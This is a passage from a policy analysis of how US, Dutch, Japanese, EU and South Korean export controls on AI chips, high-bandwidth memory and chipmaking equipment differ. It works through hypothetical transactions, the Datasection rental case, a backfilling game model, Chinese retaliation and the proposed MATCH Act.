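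Later rounds of controls covered some of these inputs. In 2025, for example, Japan added equipment that upgrades lithography machines to its control list. But Japan and the Netherlands still have no general control on parts for Chinese toolmakers, because their catch-all controls cover only weapons and military uses.

Companies may also be able to avoid the Dutch and Japanese controls by producing abroad, since neither country has an equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule. A World Bank analysis cited by CSIS found that Japanese suppliers responded to Japan's 2019 restrictions on chemical exports to South Korea by moving some production to subsidiaries there, which was legal but defeated the purpose of the controls. Moving the production of lithography machines would be much harder, and transferring the designs could require a licence.

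The gaps in the equipment lists narrowed mainly in later rounds of controls. The Netherlands added older immersion machines in 2024 and measuring equipment in 2025, and Japan extended its list in both years. Germany added equipment for wafer inspection and dry etching in July 2024, and officials told CSIS that the aim was to align with American controls. American officials reportedly asked Germany to block shipments to China of Zeiss's optical components for chipmaking machines, but Germany was reluctant.

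The allies were also trying to match American rules that kept changing. The United States tightened its controls again on 17 October 2023, less than seven weeks after the Dutch rules took effect. BIS preferred to act with allies, but Thea Kendler, its assistant secretary for export administration, said it "could not wait" for them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Could Not Wait' for Allies to Impose Similar Chip Controls* (2023). McGuire (2025) told a House hearing in November 2025 that significant gaps remained between American and allied equipment controls.

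### Requiring a licence and refusing one

Two countries that control the same machine may still refuse different sales. In 2023 the United States generally presumed that it would refuse sales of advanced equipment to Chinese companies, but Japan reportedly had no such presumption. Dutch policy is harder to establish because, as CSIS pointed out, the government may never publish changes to it.

The Netherlands effectively banned exports of EUV machines to China without adding a new entry to a control list. The machines already required an export licence, and in 2019, after American pressure, the Dutch government stopped granting licences for China.

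A narrow presumption of denial can also achieve very little. In December 2020, the United States applied one to SMIC, but only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. Almost all the machines that can make such chips can also make older ones, so the policy covered few items. American officials approved 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021, according to a Reuters analysis cited by CSIS. Industry sources said refusals became the norm for SMIC's most advanced factories after August 2021.

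Counting the licences granted for each type of machine and customer would be a better test of alignment than comparing control lists.

### Sales to China since the deal

China remained a large market for both countries' toolmakers. About half of Japan's chipmaking equipment sales went there in the first three quarters of 2024, according to CSIS. ASML earned 27% of its 2025 revenue in China and roughly 16% in the United States, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. In January 2023, before the Dutch controls, ASML expected China to provide 14% of that year's revenue.

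The Netherlands and Japan never tried to stop all sales to China, so these sales do not prove that the controls failed. A factory making chips for cars can lawfully buy many older machines. But some of these machines can also help make advanced chips, and a company can move them between production lines after delivery.

American officials were dissatisfied with the allies' continued sales. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that other countries could not be allowed to undermine American controls "by backfilling" (van Gerven, 2025, *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*). He threatened unilateral action if countries including Japan and the Netherlands did not comply. In 2026, members of Congress proposed the MATCH Act to force closer alignment.

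The figures for Japan end in 2024 and those for ASML in 2025, so they do not show whether sales fell in 2026. But CSIS reported that the Chinese memory makers YMTC and CXMT, the country's main producer of working memory, still relied heavily on ASML equipment that year.

### The effect on Chinese chip production

Chinese chipmakers' earliest reported setbacks came from the American rules. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* reports that YMTC laid off 10% of its workforce, and that SMIC warned in February 2023 that a new $7.6 billion plant would be delayed by one to two quarters because it could not get key equipment. Japan and the Netherlands had not yet announced their new controls when SMIC gave its warning.

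The best-known evidence that the controls failed also came too early to test the Japanese and Dutch ones. On 29 August 2023, Huawei launched a phone with a processor that SMIC had made using a 7-nanometre process, the generation TSMC had used for Nvidia's A100. The American rules were meant to push Chinese chipmaking back to a much older level. The launch came three days before the Dutch controls took effect, and SMIC had been selling simpler 7-nanometre chips in July 2022, so it already had the machines it needed.

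Industry sources told CSIS that about half of these chips on each SMIC wafer worked, compared with 76% at TSMC in 2017, before TSMC adopted EUV for this process. SMIC could make about 35,000 advanced wafers a month and used roughly a third of that capacity for 7-nanometre chips. CSIS estimated that the full capacity could yield perhaps 10 million AI chips a year, even with many defects. This was a hypothetical maximum, because phone chips needed some of that capacity and AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory.

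Researchers disagree about the overall effect. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that equipment controls have significantly set back China's efforts to make AI chips. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls have made limited progress towards their goals, while China's drive for self-reliance has clearly accelerated. Douglas Fuller, a specialist in China's chip industry, found that the setbacks were smaller than expected, which he blamed on loose American licensing, but also that China had made little headway in replacing critical foreign equipment.

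Chinese toolmakers were already replacing foreign suppliers before the controls, so it is uncertain how much the controls accelerated this. Fuller estimated that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market grew from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022, almost all of which preceded the October rules. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* adds that Naura, a leading toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. According to the paper, there is no simple relationship between export controls and the pace of Chinese progress.

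The controls may have contributed more to later growth. The ten largest Chinese equipment makers increased their revenue by 39% in the first half of 2023, to $2.2 billion, according to a Chinese consultancy cited by CSIS. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that America's broad unilateral controls "turbocharged" efforts to replace American tools because Chinese buyers no longer trusted American suppliers. In December 2025, China also told chip factories to buy at least half their equipment from domestic companies.

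China's progress in making its own chipmaking machines has varied greatly by type. By August 2023, AMEC said it had 14 etching tools for advanced memory in mass production and another 21 that had passed laboratory tests. In lithography, Chinese production met only about 1% of the country's needs in 2026, according to CSIS. Dutch and Japanese controls therefore probably have their greatest effect in lithography. The two countries held more than 99% of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019, and Chinese factories have few alternatives.

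## Which transactions would the three treat differently?

By late 2026 the EU, Japan and South Korea had similar control-list entries for AI chips, but the same sale could still have different outcomes in each. The four transactions below are hypothetical, except for the cases of the Japanese company Datasection and the Korean memory plants in China. American law can apply to all four alongside local law, and a licence under one does not replace a licence under the other.

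### Reselling imported servers to a trader abroad

Suppose a data-centre company is replacing its equipment. It wants to sell 50 servers, each with eight Nvidia H200s, to a trading firm in Malaysia.

Local law requires an export licence in all three jurisdictions, even though the company imported the servers. In Germany, BAFA decides under entry 4A507 of the EU's common list, and in Japan, METI decides under Article 48. In South Korea, the trade ministry decides, assuming the Korean entry uses the same performance threshold as the other two.

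Officials in all three jurisdictions would ask who will use the servers and for what. A trader who buys for resale may not know, so a refusal is likely unless the trader can name a credible final customer. None of the three laws requires a refusal, and German and Japanese officials could reach different decisions on the same buyer.

The German seller also needs a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), even if it has never dealt with an American firm. US law treats the sale as a reexport, and Malaysia is one of the five countries for which BIS introduced a licence requirement in November 2026. But EU export law does not make an American licence a condition of export, so a customs officer in Hamburg would check for BAFA's approval rather than the American licence.

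If the trader were in Switzerland, the local rules would be stricter than the American ones. BIS requires no licence for Switzerland as a destination, but the Japanese and EU lists apply to every country, although an EU exporter might be able to use the standing authorisation for close partners.

Whether a sale needs a licence can also depend on who owns the buyer. Suppose the German company sells its servers to a Chinese-owned trader in Munich. American law requires a licence for this in-country transfer because the buyer has a Chinese parent. EU law doesn't, because the servers stay in the EU. Japanese and South Korean export law likewise doesn't require a licence for goods sold domestically.

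The Munich trader would need BAFA's approval to send the servers out of the EU later. A trader planning to divert them would not apply, and BAFA would have no record of the first sale. The EU's single market makes this harder to police, because the servers can move from Germany to a buyer in Cyprus or Poland without an export licence. The seller must state on the commercial documents that the goods need a licence if they leave the EU, but an authority in another country would then have to notice the export.

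The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) lets "bona fide" data-centre operators continue the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of chips they already have, but does not make clear whether "disposal" includes resale. A Chinese-owned operator in Frankfurt might argue that selling old servers counts as disposal. The bureau would probably answer that a sale to another restricted company is a new transfer and needs its own licence.

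The results differ more for older chips. Nvidia's A100 falls between the American threshold and the higher one that the EU and Japan use. A company selling A100 servers to the Malaysian trader would therefore need a BIS licence but usually not a European or Japanese one, though Finland may be an exception because of its national list. South Korea would probably treat the servers as the EU and Japan do.

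A100s are still useful, although they are six years old and it takes many of them to match a modern cluster. CSIS notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used A100s it had stockpiled before the 2022 controls to train a leading open model released in 2024. Companies are also more likely to sell A100s than newer chips, because data centres replace their oldest equipment first.

### Renting chips to a Chinese-owned company

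Now suppose the company keeps its chips and rents 2,000 H200s to a Chinese-owned AI developer, which uses them over the internet.

None of the three laws clearly covers remote use of chips that stay in the country, so local authorities in Frankfurt, Osaka and Seoul have no decision to make, whoever owns the customer. An authority with evidence of a link to weapons could intervene, but its legal basis would be uncertain because its catch-all powers deal mainly with goods, technology and technical help.

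The American position changed on 19 November 2026. The rental has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 32 million, well above the new limit of 12 million, so the operator needs a BIS licence. BIS reviews these applications case by case and can approve some of them. It can put foreign companies that evade the rule on the Entity List or temporarily bar exports to them. Either penalty could force a company whose business is renting out Nvidia chips to close.

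### The Datasection case

The best-known example of such a rental involves Datasection, a Tokyo-listed company that moved from marketing services into AI data centres. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the Chinese internet company Tencent was using Nvidia's B200 chips in Osaka through Datasection. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is newer than the H200's. The report, summarised in Benzinga's *Tencent Taps Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips Through Japan Cloud Deal* (2025), cited people familiar with the matter who said that Datasection had more than $1.2 billion in contracts, tied largely to one customer, and that most of its first batch of chips would go to Tencent for three years.

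Datasection's own documents support much of this. Its July *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) says the company had agreed to buy 625 servers with 5,000 B200s for a planned data centre in Osaka Prefecture. The customer was "one of the world's largest cloud service providers", and the contract ran through a business partner, NowNaw Japan. Its *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025) describes a second contract, signed that October through the same partner, again with an unnamed customer.

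The identification of Tencent depends on anonymous sources. Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* reports that Barron's also named Tencent, citing a person who had learned of the connection through business dealings. The two newspapers may have had separate sources or shared one. Tencent told the Financial Times that its use of cloud services was "transparent and legal", a statement that neither confirms nor denies the Osaka contract.

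The amount of computing power Tencent has received from Osaka is also uncertain. By mid-2026 Datasection was receiving servers with a newer chip, the B300, at a Japanese site it was still preparing for operation, according to Telecompaper's *DataSection deploys Nvidia B300 GPU servers to Japan's first AI data centre*. On 16 November the company cut its sales forecast for the year to March 2027 from ¥162.2 billion to ¥17.3 billion. EconoTimes' *Datasection Cuts Sales Forecast 89% After ¥80 Billion AI Order Is Terminated* (2026) reports that the new forecast leaves out one Japanese and two overseas projects because they were delayed.

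Most of the remaining forecast is ¥10.2 billion from an overseas data centre already operating and a ¥5.6 billion fee from the terminated order. That leaves about ¥1.5 billion for everything else, which looks far too little to include a year's rent on 5,000 B200s. The delayed Japanese project may therefore be the Osaka centre. If so, the reports that Tencent was "using" the chips there described a contract more than a working service.

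There is no evidence that the new BIS rule caused the cut, although Datasection published the forecast on the day BIS filed the rule. The company blamed the terminated order, delays and long negotiations over server specifications. In August, the owner of one overseas building had told Datasection of plans to end the agreement for the site.

### How the new American rule affects such rentals

The Osaka contract, as reported, would exceed the American limit. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 5,000 of them total 180 million, which is 15 times the limit. About 330 B200s would reach it.

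Using NowNaw Japan as an intermediary would not avoid the rule, because BIS covers direct and indirect access. Dividing the chips between Osaka and another site might not help either, because, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS adds together data centres that share resources and balance work over a network. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

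The licence deadline depends on when the rental began. A data centre that was already supplying Tencent on this scale before 19 November has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If the Osaka centre had not started, Datasection would need a licence before it could begin.

The legality of any earlier use is open to dispute. BIS claims that its older controls already covered data centres used mainly by a Chinese company, which would include a centre built largely for Tencent. An Nvidia spokesperson had defended such arrangements, saying that the rules "by design" let approved firms build and run clouds outside controlled countries. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) also described the rentals as legal when BIS was studying them that August, after the release of the Chinese AI model Kimi K3 had been followed by greater attention to them.

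Congress could settle part of this argument by covering remote access in statute. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to do so, the Remote Access Security Act, by 12 November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). A statute would give BIS a firmer legal basis than a rule that narrows the agency's earlier opinions.

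Some Chinese use will remain lawful without a licence. For example, the rule exempts the recommender systems of Tencent's large social networks. The same chips could train a general AI model at other times, so an operator relying on the exemption would need to know what its customer is running. Rentals below the limit are also exempt from the new requirement. A Chinese developer could rent a few hundred H200s at each of several unconnected sites, although chips spread out this way are much less useful for training one large model.

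BIS has removed the control-list entry for model weights, so a customer that lawfully rents computing power in Osaka to train a model can generally download that model in Shenzhen. Any control therefore has to apply before or during the rental.

### Selling high-bandwidth memory to a Chinese chip designer

Suppose a Chinese company has designed an AI processor that needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, as an H200 does. The company orders 60,000 stacks from SK Hynix in South Korea, enough for 10,000 processors.

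South Korea's trade ministry would probably have nothing to decide, because neither the AI-chip entry nor the law on national core technology covers sales of finished memory. The catch-all control would apply only if the memory stacks might contribute to weapons.

The outcome therefore depends on the American rule. BIS controls high-bandwidth memory stacks that can transfer more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, and current stacks exceed that limit. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, SK Hynix would have to apply to BIS for a licence, and it should expect a refusal.

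When the United States relaxed its controls in January 2026, it did not include memory sold on its own. A Chinese company can therefore seek case-by-case approval to buy 10,000 finished H200s, which contain 60,000 memory stacks, but it faces a stricter policy if it wants the same number of stacks for its own processors. This makes sense if the aim is to keep Chinese customers dependent on American chips, but it is harder to justify to South Korea, whose companies lose a direct customer.

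The EU and Japanese 2025 updates have no entry for loose memory stacks either. A Dutch distributor could resell Korean stacks to China without an EU licence, but American law would still apply to the stacks. Micron, an American company that makes memory in Hiroshima, would also need a US licence, but not a Japanese one, to sell high-bandwidth memory to a Chinese chip designer.

### The Korean memory plants in China

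Samsung and SK Hynix also have large factories in China. Samsung's plant in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Dalian make storage memory (NAND). SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi makes working memory (DRAM), the type companies stack to make high-bandwidth memory.

If one of these factories sold memory to a Chinese customer, the sale would not need a Korean export licence for goods, because the memory would not be shipped from South Korea. The United States would treat a sale of controlled memory as a transfer within China and require a licence. In practice, governments influence these factories mainly by controlling the machines and know-how the factories need.

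BIS gave both companies standing permission in 2023 to bring American equipment into their Chinese plants. It withdrew the permission at the end of 2025, so the companies now need further American approvals to keep the plants supplied. BIS said it would license what the existing plants need to operate, but not expansion or technical upgrades.

Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, cites a Reuters report that SK Hynix wanted to install more American equipment at its plant in Dalian, China, and use the extra revenue to help pay for a possible $45 billion investment in New York. The Commerce Department was reluctant because the equipment could increase the plant's capacity or improve its technology. Lee argues that Washington is imposing heavy costs on companies whose investment it wants. That is a fair criticism of the policy's consistency, but it does not answer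 the department's concern about expanding or upgrading a plant in China.

A listed Dutch lithography machine also needs a Dutch export licence to go to Wuxi, even if the buyer is South Korean, and a listed Japanese etching machine needs one from METI, Japan's trade ministry. South Korea's technology law may require a South Korean chipmaker to get approval before moving protected manufacturing know-how to its own Chinese plant. One upgrade could therefore need permission from the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and US governments, each for a different part.

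Officials might still approve sales to a Korean-owned plant in China that they would refuse to a Chinese-owned one. The Korean owner has its own reasons to protect its technology and can tell officials where a machine is and what it produces. But the machine remains in China, where the owner may one day have to sell the plant or give up some control over it.

### Servicing a machine already in China

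For the last case, suppose a Chinese factory that makes advanced AI chips received an immersion lithography machine before the controls took effect, and the machine has now broken down. The repair requires an engineer, a replacement part and diagnostic software, and each can fall under a different rule.

EU law controls technical assistance only when it is linked to the weapons and military uses covered by the EU's catch-all rules. A Dutch engineer who brings no controlled items can therefore repair a machine that a factory uses to make commercial AI chips without a licence. Japan and South Korea likewise limit their general controls on services to those linked to weapons of mass destruction. Under the US Persons Rule, an American hired directly by the factory would need a BIS licence to do the same repair.

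Quiet pressure from the Dutch and Japanese governments may stop a toolmaker from sending staff abroad, but it does not bind former employees. South Korea's law on national core technology might stop an engineer from passing on protected know-how, but it would not cover ordinary repairs that don't involve it.

Local officials have more grounds to control a replacement part because it crosses a border. A component specially designed for a listed machine generally needs an export licence from the Dutch government or METI. A standard pump or valve usually needs none, although the American catch-all rule for advanced chip factories can apply if the part falls under US jurisdiction.

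South Korea does not have the American exemption that the Netherlands and Japan have, so a Korean company may need American permission to send a component that requires no licence under Korean law.

The EU, Japan and South Korea all treat sending controlled software or technical data to China as an export, whether it goes on a laptop or by email. But their control lists mostly cover the know-how to develop or produce equipment. Instructions for a routine repair may fall outside them, so the seller would have to check each file.

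Refusing to service a machine can have a faster effect than refusing to sell a new one. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, and a factory that cannot get it may produce fewer working chips. The effect is weaker if the factory has stored spare parts or hired people experienced enough to do the maintenance.

### Results of the four transactions

The table assumes that the seller has no evidence of a weapons-related use and that South Korea's AI-chip threshold is a TPP of 6,000.

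| Transaction | EU | Japan | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 servers sold to a trader in Malaysia | Licence from a national authority; refusal likely if the final user is unknown | Licence from METI; refusal likely if the final user is unknown | Licence from the trade ministry; refusal likely if the final user is unknown | BIS licence |
| A100 servers sold to the same trader | Usually no licence; Finland may require one | No licence | Probably no licence | BIS licence |
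| H200 servers sold to a Chinese-owned trader at home | No licence | No licence | No licence | BIS licence |
| 2,000 H200s rented to a Chinese-owned developer | No licence | No licence | No licence | BIS licence; case-by-case review |
| High-bandwidth memory sold to a Chinese chip designer | No licence | No licence | Probably no licence | BIS licence; refusal likely |
| Engineer's work at an advanced Chinese factory | No licence | No licence | No licence, unless it transfers national core technology | Licence for an American hired by the factory |
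| Specially designed part for a listed machine | Licence from a national authority | Licence from METI | Depends on the Korean list | May need a BIS licence, especially from South Korea |

The clearest routes for diversion are in the second and third rows. In both, someone can buy AI hardware without any local official reviewing the sale, then send it on to a forbidden user. Lowering the EU and Japanese thresholds to 4,800 would close the gap for A100s. It would not affect domestic sales, which local authorities would learn of only if they had to be reported.

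Rentals and memory sales to Chinese customers are a different problem because local law allows them, so nobody has to hide the final user from METI or the Korean trade ministry. Only American law restricts Chinese companies' access to this computing power and these components. The United States can enforce its memory rule effectively because the two large manufacturers it covers depend on American machines. Enforcement may be weaker against small data-centre operators, which are more numerous and can hide a customer behind an intermediary.

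The gap in servicing controls helps Chinese factories keep the machines they already own running, so it affects future chip production more than the movement of finished AI chips.

Most other differences matter little to a smuggler, such as whether BAFA or METI issues the licence, or whether a server has its own entry or falls under the entry for its processor. The number of authorities in the EU does matter, because a seller can move goods to another member state before exporting them. The lack of an entry for memory has little effect in the EU, which has no major producer, but in South Korea it leaves the world's largest supply of memory outside local control.

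## Why do the three not converge, and what remedies are proposed?

Each of the three governments could close some of its remaining gaps by amending its control list. South Korea could list high-bandwidth memory, for example, and the EU and Japan could lower their thresholds for AI chips to the American level. They hesitate because foreign rivals might take the lost sales, China might retaliate, and they doubt that Washington will keep to its own policy. Japan and South Korea also recently had an export-control dispute with each other.

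### Backfilling

Suppose companies in two states, A and B, sell interchangeable chipmaking machines to China. A state that refuses export licences costs its companies sales worth 2. If both refuse, Chinese chipmaking slows, and each state values the added security at 3. If only one refuses, China buys from the other, so the refusal adds no security and the state that still sells gains the 2 its rival gave up. The table shows each state's result compared with both selling, with A's result first.

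| | B restrains | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| A sells | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B restrains, A gets 1 by also restraining (3 in security minus 2 in sales) but 2 by selling. If B sells, A loses 2 by restraining and gets 0 by selling. A therefore does better by selling whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both sell and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had restrained.

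Paying states that restrain can change this. When both restrain, either could gain 1 by switching to selling, so a payment of more than 1 makes joint restraint stable. With a payment of 1.5, each state gets 2.5 if both restrain and only 2 if it sells while the other restrains. But a state that restrained alone would still be 0.5 worse off than if it had sold, so each has to trust the other to restrain. A payment of more than 2 covers all the lost sales, making restraint the better choice whatever the other state does.

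A penalty on states that sell has the same two thresholds, but the allies bear the cost instead of the state that pays them.

An enforceable promise not to backfill would also help. If A could not take over B's lost sales, it would get 0 by selling while B held back, less than the 1 it gets when both hold back. The 2023 deal on chipmaking equipment reportedly included such a promise. Repetition can have a similar effect if the two states face the same choice every year and each would respond to a breach by selling from then on. A state that sells while the other holds back gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year, so it has reason to hold back if it values next year's benefits at least half as much as this year's. Both solutions require each state to see what the other is selling, but governments rarely publish individual licensing decisions.

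In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (2026), Sojun Park, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that the United States must acknowledge and compensate for the uneven burden its controls place on allied economies if it wants their cooperation to last. Japan agreed to restrict equipment in 2023 even though some policymakers and business leaders in Tokyo feared provoking Beijing and hurting companies that relied on Chinese customers.

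Full compensation would be expensive. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). It sold €11.7 billion of goods and services in its third quarter, so at that rate its sales to China would be more than €2 billion a quarter. The loss might be smaller, because demand from AI companies is strong and ASML could sell some of the machines elsewhere. A fair payment would therefore be hard to set, since ASML would have a strong incentive to report the higher figure.

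Washington could compensate its allies without paying them cash, by offering tariff relief, orders for allied equipment or more generous licences for the Korean plants in China. It has so far done little of this for South Korea. Lee notes that after the Commerce Department hesitated over SK Hynix's plans for its Dalian plant, the Chinese newspaper Global Times quickly urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

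The example fits some products better than others. Etching machines, deposition machines and spare parts have suppliers in several countries, so a country that restricts exports alone may achieve little. ASML has no rival in EUV lithography, so Dutch restrictions work there even if no other country joins. High-bandwidth memory is closer to EUV lithography. South Korea's main foreign competitor is Micron, which US law already restricts, so South Korea has less to fear from competitors taking over its sales to China than from losing those sales.

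### Chinese retaliation

The Nexperia crisis of 2025 is the clearest case of an ally being harmed by a dispute over American export controls. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands, makes simple chips for car parts such as airbags and lights. Carmakers cannot easily replace these chips because substitutes need certification. *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026) describes how the crisis developed.

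In December 2024 the United States put Nexperia's parent company, Wingtech, on its Entity List. In September 2025 BIS extended such restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by a listed one, which included Nexperia. By the end of that month the Dutch government had used Cold War-era emergency powers to take control of Nexperia's Dutch operations. Nexperia's chief executive soon lost his post, and an independent administrator took over Wingtech's voting rights. The Dutch government denied acting in direct response to American pressure, but court documents show that Dutch officials had told Nexperia it might get an exemption from the American restrictions if it removed its chief executive.

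China then stopped Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. More than 70% of the company's chips go through China for assembly, testing or packaging, so the effect was quick. Volvo and Volkswagen warned that factories might close, and Honda shut down facilities in Mexico, according to CSIS. Within days of these warnings, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce. The truce delayed the American ownership rule by a year, and on 1 November China said it would ease its restrictions on Nexperia. The Netherlands later gave up control of the company as a gesture of goodwill.

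Seizing a company is a much more drastic step than refusing an export licence, so the Dutch case does not show how China would respond to an ordinary control. China took no step on the same scale after the Dutch published their lithography rules in 2023, although within days it announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. The crisis does show that other countries can bear the consequences of a US rule. Washington wrote the ownership rule, but European car factories ran short of parts, and the US and Chinese presidents settled the matter without the Netherlands.

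China has also put pressure on Japan and South Korea, though over other disputes. In October 2025 it sanctioned five American subsidiaries of the Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean for assisting a US trade investigation, then suspended the sanctions for a year. In January 2026, after Japan's prime minister spoke of a possible military response to an attack on Taiwan, China banned exports of dual-use items to Japan's armed forces and for uses that would strengthen them. It also threatened to punish anyone in a third country who passed such items on, which resembles the American approach to reexports. That April it combined its separate powers over exports and foreign sanctions in new regulations on supply-chain security. CSIS expects China to use these regulations sooner because of the MATCH Act, the American bill on allied equipment controls.

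Tan proposes collective retaliation. If China cut off one member of a group, the others would together restrict goods that China could not easily replace, such as precision machine tools, chemical ingredients and aircraft parts. The EU and the United States each take 15% to 16% of Chinese exports, so a joint threat would be stronger than one from the Netherlands alone. Tan argues that European governments cannot cooperate with Washington without angering Beijing, and that they should prepare to bear the consequences.

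Collective retaliation is vulnerable to backfilling, because if most members stop selling machine tools to China, a member that continues can take their customers. Tan accepts that the threat works only if nobody defects. Members would also have to trust the United States to join in despite some harm to itself. In the Nexperia case, the United States made a separate agreement with China that solved its own problems too. Retaliation would not have given Volkswagen its chips either. To secure chip supplies, Tan proposes joint investment in assembly plants outside China, which would take years.

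The EU has a weaker version of this defence. Since December 2023, its Anti-Coercion Instrument has let the EU respond to economic pressure on a member state with tariffs or limits on trade and investment. The member states decide by qualified majority whether coercion has occurred, so one reluctant government cannot block the decision. The instrument does not oblige Japan or South Korea to help the EU, or the EU to help them.

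### Doubts about Washington

The American decision in January 2026 to consider H200 sales to China case by case undermined Washington's argument for allied restraint. TSMC needs ASML's EUV machines to make the H200, and the Netherlands has given up selling them to China. Tan concludes that Washington treats burden-sharing as a "one-way street", in which allied companies lose Chinese customers while an American company gains them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and says the changes make planning difficult for supply-chain partners such as the Netherlands and Japan.

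The United States has a coherent reply. A finished chip gives a Chinese developer computing power but does not help China make the next one, whereas a lithography machine can print chips for decades. Selling older processors may also keep Chinese developers using American products. CSIS describes such exports as part of the administration's strategy to keep market share and leverage. The H200 is also no longer Nvidia's best chip, and its sale comes with conditions.

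This reply justifies treating chips and machines differently, but it is a weaker justification for the stricter American policy on high-bandwidth memory. It also gives allies no indication of how long the policy will last. An ally that changes its law and loses customers cannot easily reverse the decision when the White House changes its policy.

Tan proposes that BIS discuss additions to the Entity List with economic partners in advance, through a revived EU–US Trade and Technology Council, and that governments work out together how China might respond. BIS may not be able to do this at present. CSIS reports that the bureau has cut back staff contacts with foreign governments, restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings and lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements.

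### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress have proposed the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would give allies a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking equipment and extend American jurisdiction over their exports if they did not. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the Senate sponsors argue that the same rules should apply to American and allied companies.

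The first House version came before the U.S. Congress in April 2026 and gave allies 150 days. Legislators soon dropped a blanket ban on tools that etch at very low temperatures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. In June, Representative Michael Baumgartner's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a revised version to the annual defence bill.

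Under Baumgartner's text, BIS and the State Department would have 90 days to identify "key chokepoint" equipment and components, meaning those that China and other countries of concern cannot make in high volume at comparable quality. They would also identify key factories in those countries, including plants that make advanced chips and all Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment. American diplomats would meanwhile ask supplier countries to adopt two sets of controls:

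- a presumption of denial for chokepoint equipment going anywhere in a country of concern, with a licence requirement for servicing it
- a presumption of denial for a much wider range of goods going to the key factories, and a licence requirement for servicing there

After 240 days the agencies would have to certify that all supplier countries had complied, or name those that had not. The Commerce Secretary could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if allies were taking "concrete, verifiable steps". Otherwise the Secretary would have to impose American controls on the named countries' exports, for example by removing their exemptions or restricting essential components. ASML makes its deep-ultraviolet light sources in San Diego, so Washington could restrict its machines by controlling the supply of that component.

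An ally could later escape these controls by adopting its own. The United States would reimpose them if the ally weakened its rules or approved licences too freely, so the comparison would include licensing practice as well as control lists. The section would expire after five years.

The text also exempts existing factories in China that remain foreign-owned, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, which is important for South Korea. The main burden would fall on toolmakers, and IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) names Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron as companies that could suffer alongside ASML. German suppliers such as Zeiss could also be affected because the definition includes components.

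*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that by 9 December 2026 the MATCH Act was in the House's final version of the defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days. A day earlier, IO+ had reported Senator Ruben Gallego's view that the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. The final terms may differ from the June text. If they do not, and the act becomes law in December, the deadline for allies would fall in August 2027, or October with the extension.

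The case for the bill is that negotiation has been slow and incomplete. Four years after the first American rules, Dutch and Japanese law still has no general control on parts for Chinese toolmakers or on repairs at advanced commercial factories. In the example of two suppliers, the bill would be a large penalty on selling. It would apply to every supplier country at once, so the Netherlands would not have to worry about losing customers to Japan.

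The Dutch government has campaigned against the U.S. chip export control bill. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China. *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's summary of a Politico report, says Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said afterwards that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed" and that European controls had "no leakage". That may be true of listed machines, but European law mostly does not restrict servicing or unlisted parts.

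One of CSIS's practical objections is that China could single out one EU member state for retaliation, because member states enforce EU controls themselves. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan each controlled items outside the Wassenaar list on their own, which contradicts CSIS's argument that they cannot. Its point about political consent is stronger, since a government that adopts a control under threat has less reason to enforce it well.

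Sponsors of the U.S. Senate version accept part of this criticism. Their text describes a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" as the best and most sustainable way to align controls. Under Baumgartner's version, the agencies would assess what incentives allies would need, but the bill provides no money for those incentives. The deadline could also repeat a problem from 2023 by giving Chinese factories about eight months' notice to stockpile machines and parts.

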